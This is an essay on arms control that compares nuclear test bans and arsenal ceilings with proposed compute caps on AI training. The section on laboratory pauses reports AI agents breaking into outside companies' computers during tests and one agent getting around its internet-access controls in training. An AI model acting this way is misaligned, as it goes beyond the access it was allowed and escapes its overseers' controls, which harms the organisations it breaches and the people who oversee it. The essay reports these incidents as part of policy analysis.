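The two arsenals did not have to match exactly, since an American lead in multiple-warhead missiles offset the Soviet lead in launchers. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, signed alongside SALT I, helped protect this balance by allowing each side only two defended sites, so neither could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation.

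An AI leader may expect much more from staying ahead than another thousand warheads ever offered. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country, losing it costs 100, and a cap that stops the race is worth zero to both. If *p* is a country's chance of winning, then

**value of racing = 100 × p − 100 × (1 − p)**

For two evenly matched countries, racing is worth zero on average, so any cost or danger in the race makes the cap the better choice. If one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 60 to it and minus 60 to its rival, so the rival wants a cap and the leader refuses.

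The danger of racing can change whether the leader prefers a cap. If racing also brings some chance of a catastrophe worth minus 1,000 to each country, the leader does better with a cap once that chance exceeds about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent, a figure that Scher and colleagues use for the risk of human extinction, racing is worth about minus 46 to the leader. These values are invented, and under the same formula a government that put the danger at 1 per cent would prefer to race. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead. They expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk, so their case depends on persuading the country that is ahead.

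An agreement could also create some of the missing vulnerability. Under the MIRI draft, each side would gather its chips in declared buildings, where a rival could watch them and, if necessary, disable them. Scher and colleagues think this would help deter cheating, and they mention a stronger option that would let each country permanently switch off the other's chips. A country in the lead would accept either arrangement only if it already wanted the agreement.

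### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI several times in the autumn of 2026. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping ended a three-day summit in Washington in late September by agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump ruled out closer cooperation. He said the United States led by at least a year, and explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

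He reasons like the leader in the example and gives no weight to a shared danger. This reasoning rules out inspections as well as caps, since inspectors cannot check a training run that nobody will open to them.

Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, expects the dialogue to begin with notices of incidents, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. He thinks competition over chips and computing power will limit wider cooperation. He notes that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed pacing frontier development while blocking chip sales to China. He says Beijing is likely to judge such a proposal by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits.

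Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of the three-way summit. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

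A rule about who makes a military decision does not limit training runs or chips, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI. Trump sounded somewhat more open to regulation than he had in September. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told reporters both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" is his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". By late November neither government had announced a limit on compute.

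The incident channel is still a plausible first step. Scher and colleagues include hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the measures that governments could take now, and the superpowers set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before SALT I. But during those nine years the Soviet Union also came close to parity with the United States, and the American government is trying to prevent China from doing the same in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that the most capable chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. These controls may slow Chinese training, but they also give Beijing reason to think that Washington means to keep its lead, which makes an equal cap harder to negotiate.

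## Which limits lasted

A country deciding whether to accept a compute cap also has to judge how long its rivals would keep to it. Nuclear test bans have lasted much longer than arsenal ceilings, the last of which ended in February 2026. The three test treaties that took effect are still in force, and most governments act as though the 1996 ban were in force too.

### How the ceilings ended

SALT II never became binding. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the vote never took place.

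The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and ended in a dispute about one missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia first denied having such a missile. It later displayed the missile in question, the 9M729, but said its range was just under 500 kilometres, where the ban began. It also accused the United States of putting missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could demand a visit to help settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building many missiles with banned ranges.

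New START came apart in stages.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both sides stopped inspections because of the pandemic |
| February 2021 | They extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed |
| August 2022 | Russia refused to let inspections restart |
| February 2023 | Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits |
| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expired |

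Inspections stopped almost six years before the limit did. President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a time after it ended. According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian daily Kommersant, Washington was not interested because it did not want to limit its own arsenal while China's was growing. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August, and there was still no successor to the treaty when the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in November.

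ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three countries could one day promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to pass 700 even if it loads every launcher it has. The limit would therefore be easier for China to accept, but would hardly restrain it.

### The testing norm since October 2025

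More than 2,000 nuclear explosions have taken place since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Robert Floyd of the test-ban organisation gave these figures in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). By September 2026 the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, but several of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force had not done so.

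President Trump put the norm in doubt in late October 2025, when he announced that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it already does so in many ways. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, others that he meant missile flight tests. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up. A year later the US government had still not said plainly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

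Trump justified the order by accusing Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), the US State Department has raised concerns about the two countries' activities since 2019. The most specific accusation, about a tiny seismic event in China in June 2020, remains unproven.

The United States has since set off a large conventional explosion in Nevada, inside a big cavity dug about 300 metres underground, to imitate a nuclear test muffled by decoupling. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the aim was to get better at detecting the kind of test that China allegedly conducts. The experiment is a sensible response to an accusation that nobody can confirm, and it should add to the very thin evidence on decoupling.

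Putin answered on 5 November 2025 that Russia had no plans to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond in kind if the United States or another signatory carried out a full-scale test. The Russian defence ministry and the state nuclear company were told to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya just in case, according to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said the moratorium was still in place and called Trump's order a direct threat to it, according to Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*. Two months later Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests altogether (quoted in Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026).

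As of late November 2026, no country was known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea in September 2017. But Russia says it will test if the United States does, and the United States claims a right to match tests that Russia denies conducting. If either country wrongly believed the other had tested in secret, that could be enough to restart testing.

### Why the bans outlasted the ceilings

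The next table sorts the treaties by two features that might explain how long they lasted. It leaves out the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions, which accompanies the 1974 treaty.

| Treaty | Kind of limit | How long it was to run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | No tests in the air, in space or under water | No end date | In force |
| 1974 threshold treaty | A number, 150 kilotons | Five-year terms that renew automatically | In force |
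| 1996 test ban | No tests at all | No end date | Never in force, but widely observed |
| SALT I | A freeze on launchers | Five years | Lapsed |
| SALT II | Several numbers | To the end of 1985 | Never in force |
| INF | No missiles of certain ranges | No end date | Ended in 2019 |
| START I | Several numbers | 15 years, with extensions possible | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | Several numbers | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Expired in 2026 |

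One explanation is that a clear line lasts better than a number, though two treaties don't fit it. Everyone understands "no nuclear tests", whereas 1,550 warheads is a compromise that either side may later want to reopen. But the INF Treaty set its limit at zero, the clearest line a stock limit can have, and still collapsed. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is built around a number and has survived.

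The 150-kiloton limit has lasted because it does not depend on anyone's arsenal. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974. A warhead ceiling is based on a balance between two countries, so both find it less attractive when a third builds up its arsenal, as China did while New START was in force.

Whether a treaty lasted corresponds more closely to whether it had an expiry date. Among the treaties that took effect, those of 1963, 1974 and 1976 and the INF Treaty were set to continue unless a government acted to end them, and three of the four are still in force. SALT I, START I and New START were set to expire on a fixed date unless the parties agreed otherwise, and none is still in force. The default matters because renewal requires both governments to agree, and relations may be poor when the date arrives.

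But negotiators tend to put end dates on limits they expect to revisit, so the dates may partly be a symptom of weak commitment. End dates also do little harm when both sides still want a limit. START I expired in December 2009, and the American and Russian presidents signed New START four months later.

How much countries gave up by accepting a limit explains a good deal more. By the time the comprehensive ban opened for signature, the United States had carried out 1,030 tests and had begun to replace testing with stockpile stewardship. According to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026), France and China had each said they needed a last round of tests first. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had tested once or never, have carried out all the known explosions since then. New tests could even put the countries with long testing records at a disadvantage. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey,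 2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed testing, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

Having little to lose by stopping can't be the only reason states stopped testing, because states with short test records have stopped too. India and Pakistan could learn a lot from more tests but have carried out none since 1998, and North Korea has stopped at six. The visibility of a test may deter them. Instruments around the world detect a test of several kilotons within minutes, and nobody can plausibly call it something else. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after their 1998 tests.

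The INF dispute was different because the breach depended on a missile's range, and Russia could deny the charge for years. The current dispute over testing also concerns explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify. The norm is weakest where breaches are hardest to detect. But a government can still abandon a limit openly when breaches are easy to detect, as Russia did when it suspended New START.

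The eight treaties in the table are too few to separate these explanations. They mostly involve the same two countries, and the end of the Cold War affected several of them at once. The comparison also favours the bans, because governments chose to ban what they could most easily do without, while the ceilings restricted weapons that each side still wanted. The 1963 treaty, for instance, still allowed underground testing.

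A training cap would be more like the arsenal ceilings than the test bans in this respect. AI companies still have a use for large training runs, and they expect the next ones to be worth more than the last.

### Nuclear moratoria and laboratory pauses

Governments have also stopped testing without a treaty, and their record is mixed.

| Who stopped testing | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
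| United States, Britain and Soviet Union | Late 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 |
| Soviet Union alone | August 1985 | It resumed in February 1987, after the United States had kept testing throughout |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | October 1990 | Still holding |
| United States | September 1992 | Still holding |
| France | April 1992 | It resumed in September 1995, then stopped for good in January 1996 |

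Hall says the United States, Russia, France and Britain halted testing in 1992, but France tested again in 1995 and 1996. France is a useful case because it broke its own moratorium to finish its testing programme, then signed the permanent ban within the year.

The 1958 testing moratorium had no treaty and no agreed way to check compliance. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb two months later. Both superpowers also had new warhead designs they wanted to test. When the Soviet Union resumed, it carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, so it must have prepared many of them during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test but managed only ten tests that year.

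By the 1990s the Cold War was over, and the United States and Russia had most of the test data they needed. Each country also gave up less by halting its tests when the other did the same. The Soviet halt of 1985 had failed because the United States kept testing.

AI companies imposed their own halts in 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing a new flagship model six days later. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments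 for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around controls on its internet access. This time it said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and any work in which they use tools. It set no end date and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

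These pauses are closest to the Soviet halt of 1985, since each company acted alone and did not require a rival to pause too. They were also much shorter and narrower than any nuclear moratorium. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and no foreign government or rival could check that it had stopped. The pauses are evidence that a company will interrupt valuable work after a serious accident, but not that it would accept a lasting limit while its competitors carried on.

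Anthropic had already moved away from such a commitment in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Russia's testing policy also depends on what a rival does, but Russia can detect an American nuclear test, while Anthropic would have no reliable way to see what its competitors were training.

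### Whether a changing number can become a norm

The testing norm has had decades to settle around a rule that never changed. A training cap would have to move, because training methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, a cap that started at MIRI's level and was meant to hold capability constant would have to follow

**cap after *t* years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ**

The compute needed would fall to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 10²³ after two. After a little over four years it would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring now merely begins under MIRI's draft. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline, but they may not stop it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress.

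The draft agreement therefore lets the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect, and it keeps the number of governments that must consent small. In practice, those governments are the United States and China, acting through the Executive Council.

Because both governments must agree to a reduction, a country that benefits when better methods make the cap too loose can block one by doing nothing. The experience with expiry dates suggests reversing the default, so that the cap falls each year on a schedule unless both governments vote to hold it. START I had a modest version of this, with reductions due in three phases over seven years. A schedule would be too slow for a sudden improvement in methods, so the council would still need the power to make emergency cuts.

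The Chemical Weapons Convention probably offers the best precedent for changing technical details without reopening a treaty. Its members can update its lists of controlled chemicals through a simplified procedure, which they used in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents. But the change took effect about 20 months after the first proposal. If AI training methods became three times more efficient each year, they would become about six times more efficient in that time.

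A fixed limit can more easily become a norm than one that changes often. People outside government can't easily be outraged that a company used 4 × 10²³ FLOP in a year when the limit was 3.3 × 10²³. Frequent changes also give each side regular occasions to bargain for something else or walk away, as happened with the arsenal ceilings. Lamberth and Scharre's finding that states comply better in wartime with complete bans than with partial ones also supports a fixed limit. But a fixed compute cap would weaken every year, even though the number stayed the same, as developers got more capability from each FLOP. The 150-kiloton limit didn't have this problem, because bombs did not become more destructive per kiloton.

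A treaty could adopt "no large cluster outside a declared facility" as its lasting norm and put the training cap in an annex, where officials could revise it without changing that rule. The rule is closer to "no nuclear tests" than any FLOP figure is. It would still need a number to define "large", but an undeclared building with thousands of chips would break it under almost any definition. Small clusters are a harder case, because the threshold for "large" would have to fall as training methods improved.

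## Copyable models and improving methods

Two features of AI weaken the comparison with nuclear limits more than any others. Anyone who holds a finished model can copy it, and better training methods steadily increase the capability developers can reach under a cap set in FLOP.

### What a violation leaves behind

A state that has tested a bomb must still build an arsenal, so governments that detect the test have time to respond. Their responses have not always worked. India and Pakistan kept their weapons despite the sanctions that followed their 1998 tests, and North Korea kept testing after its first explosion.

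A training run gives them less of a chance. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. Training itself also creates many copies, because developers spread the weights across many chips and save checkpoints.

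Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a crew destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments need to stop anyone from training dangerous models in the first place. He works at MIRI, which favours a halt for other reasons too, but this part of his argument depends only on how easy software is to copy.

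Openly released weights are the hardest case. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that other governments can easily notice a large shipment of reactors, fuel or centrifuges, but very little can stop a model from spreading after its release. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little further training.

Publishing models makes a badly chosen cap harder to correct. If negotiators find that 10²⁴ FLOP was too high, they can lower the cap for future training runs, but they cannot recall models that developers have already published.

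**Stolen weights** let a government or criminal group obtain a model without training it, so a training cap does not restrict the thief. In the 1940s, Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to contain a model that had reached only a small group, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had copied it again.

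### Whether chip limits and early warning can help

One reply is that a stolen or published model can't run without chips, so a chip limit still has some effect. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The effect of a chip limit therefore depends on how many copies someone wants to run.

DeepSeek-V3's weights, for example, take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so they fit within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that MIRI's draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. The model performs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token it generates. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their top 16-bit speed would generate about 21,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 400 copies at 50 tokens a second each. A million copies at that speed would need nearly 40,000 H100s, enough to fill a data centre that satellites could usually find.

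A chip limit could thus prevent a thief from replacing a country's workforce with AI, but not from running a few hundred copies to plan a cyberattack. To stop small-scale use, governments would have to monitor inference on much smaller clusters. Barnett describes two ways to do this, either looking for forbidden kinds of work or checking that the chips run only approved models.

Another reply is that monitors could stop a forbidden run before it finishes. Daley argues that an agreement needs checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase with the violation. Speed matters because 10,000 H100s can reach MIRI's cap in three days.

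Chips could in principle enforce the cap themselves by counting operations and halting at a set total. But Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. Such mechanisms would also not affect existing chips at undeclared sites, where a run leaves almost nothing to detect from a distance.

Stopping a training run late may not be enough either. Unlike an interrupted explosion, which would leave no weapon, an interrupted run leaves its latest checkpoint, which is a working model if the run was nearly complete. The developer could also resume training from that checkpoint elsewhere, so monitors would have to control the saved weights as well as the chips. Early warning therefore works well for slow runs at declared data centres, but poorly for fast or hidden runs.

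### How quickly a FLOP gains value

The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. Ho and colleagues then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had used the same methods at different sizes within each family, so the differences showed how much capability extra compute alone added. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods and data.

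Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, with a plausible range of 1 to 50. The three Llama families gave factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and they could not explain why the last was so much higher. When they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to nine.

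Other estimates also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, depending on how one averages the data. It forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year.

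The effect on a fixed cap compounds:

**equivalent run with today's methods = cap × (yearly improvement)^years**

After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the following.

| Yearly improvement | Equivalent run with today's methods | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
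| 20 times | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

If the efficiency of training methods grew sixfold each year, then after three years a developer obeying MIRI's cap could match a training run that would take more than 200 times as much compute today. If it grew tenfold each year, the lowest cap in the proposals would by then allow training runs as capable as those the highest cap allows now.

Ho and colleagues estimate that models would gain about 0.3 points a year on the capability scale even if training compute stayed fixed. Three years would add about 0.9 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.

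Developers also differ in how much capability they get from each FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. An equal compute cap could therefore favour the country with better methods, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests allowed both sides the same explosive energy.

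### Why the drift might be slower

These projections assume that better methods help small and large runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with older and newer methods. Earlier research had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for an improvement of less than 100 times at small scales.

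They attribute most of the difference to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. The main example is the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI interprets their results as showing that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers making their runs larger, which a cap would prevent.

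Epoch AI calculates that these results imply an improvement of about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow an 11-fold gain over three years, instead of a 27-fold or 216-fold gain. But the experiments went only up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, so the calculation depends on a very long extrapolation.

A cap would also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that capability could stagnate if improvements help only in larger runs. It also suggests that researchers without access to more compute might focus on making better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past data cannot show how fast a whole industry would progress if it did the same.

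MIRI's higher figures need a similar adjustment. Reproducing an existing capability is easier than reaching a new one, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under a worldwide cap, they could still train on the outputs of existing large models, but nobody could legally train a larger one. The fast rates are therefore most relevant to capabilities that existing models already have. If those capabilities are dangerous, a cap may keep them from small developers only briefly.

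The evidence favours a drift of several times a year but cannot support a precise schedule of reductions.

### Chip caps drift too

A cap on chips has the same weakness. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens improving methods to adding hardware. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10,000 H100s could match what 270,000 can do today, though inspectors would still count 10,000. With a sixfold gain each year, they could match about 2.2 million.

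A chip cap slows the drift somewhat, because researchers need chips for the experiments that produce better methods, but how much is uncertain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, taking away three-quarters of the chips would only halve the pace.

Gan also models what happens if governments pause AI development but let the stock of chips grow. In his example, compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up in secret. Two years later it needs less than six months, so its rival has less time to respond. In his model, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

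These dates depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain or lose. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it is a good reason to cap chips as well as training. A chip cap would stop hardware growth, but better methods would still shorten the warning time.

### Lowering the thresholds

The simplest response is to lower both the training cap and the chip threshold as methods improve. If methods improved threefold each year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 1.8 after two years and to 0.6, less than one chip, after three.

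Inspectors would soon be looking for single machines, and finding hidden chips is already the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering thresholds can therefore help for a few years, but it cannot keep up with fast progress indefinitely.

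Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's reporting threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the largest training runs keep growing. A higher threshold makes sense for a rule meant to identify the few largest models, but a cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as methods improve.

### Restricting research

Governments could try to slow the improvement itself. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website restricts five kinds of research:

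- better methods for creating frontier models
- training spread across many sites or adapted to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international office would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled ones. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues also want the restrictions to cover other approaches to AI, because an approach that needed little computing power could make the training cap irrelevant.

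They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, and inspectors could treat any unapproved technique in a permitted training run as a sign of banned research.

American nuclear secrecy offers a partial precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build a nuclear industry. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech.

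AI research would be harder to restrict. Much of it is already public, and companies use the same skills to build ordinary products. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

Even a perfectly enforced research ban would not stop all progress, because developers could still adopt each other's best existing methods. If the efficiency gap between developers is as large as 61 times, the least efficient ones could improve a great deal without any new discovery. Still, a long agreement probably needs some restrictions on research. Barnett thinks they would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

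### Testing what models can do

A treaty could limit capabilities instead of FLOP, so that more efficient training would not weaken the limit. Inspectors would test each model for abilities such as designing a pathogen or automating AI research.

The main objection is that a test comes after at least some of the training, so by the time inspectors find a forbidden ability, the weights exist and someone may have copied them. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only after further training or with more computing time for each answer. Barnett adds that researchers still lack good ways to turn test scores into estimates of danger.

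Governments could instead use tests to decide when to lower the FLOP cap. Inspectors would track the best models trained under the cap and call for a reduction if those models improved faster than expected. Ho and colleagues tried a version of this on artificial data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38 per cent of cases where the pace had not changed. That false-alarm rate is too high for alarms to trigger automatic reductions, but it might be acceptable if they only prompted investigations.

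### Better weapons under a fixed limit

Nuclear weapons also improved under fixed limits. Designers could develop new types with tests well below the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit, and better guidance reduced the yield needed to destroy a target. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving a warhead's miss distance cuts the yield needed to destroy a missile silo to an eighth. A 150-kiloton warhead could then replace a 1,200-kiloton one. The treaty did not restrict guidance, much as a FLOP cap alone does not restrict training methods.

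The parallel is limited because extra accuracy stops helping once a warhead lands close enough to destroy its target, and nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. Better guidance also had to be installed in missiles, which the other side could watch in flight tests and count under the arsenal ceilings. A better training method can spread through a published paper, and developers can use it on chips they already own.
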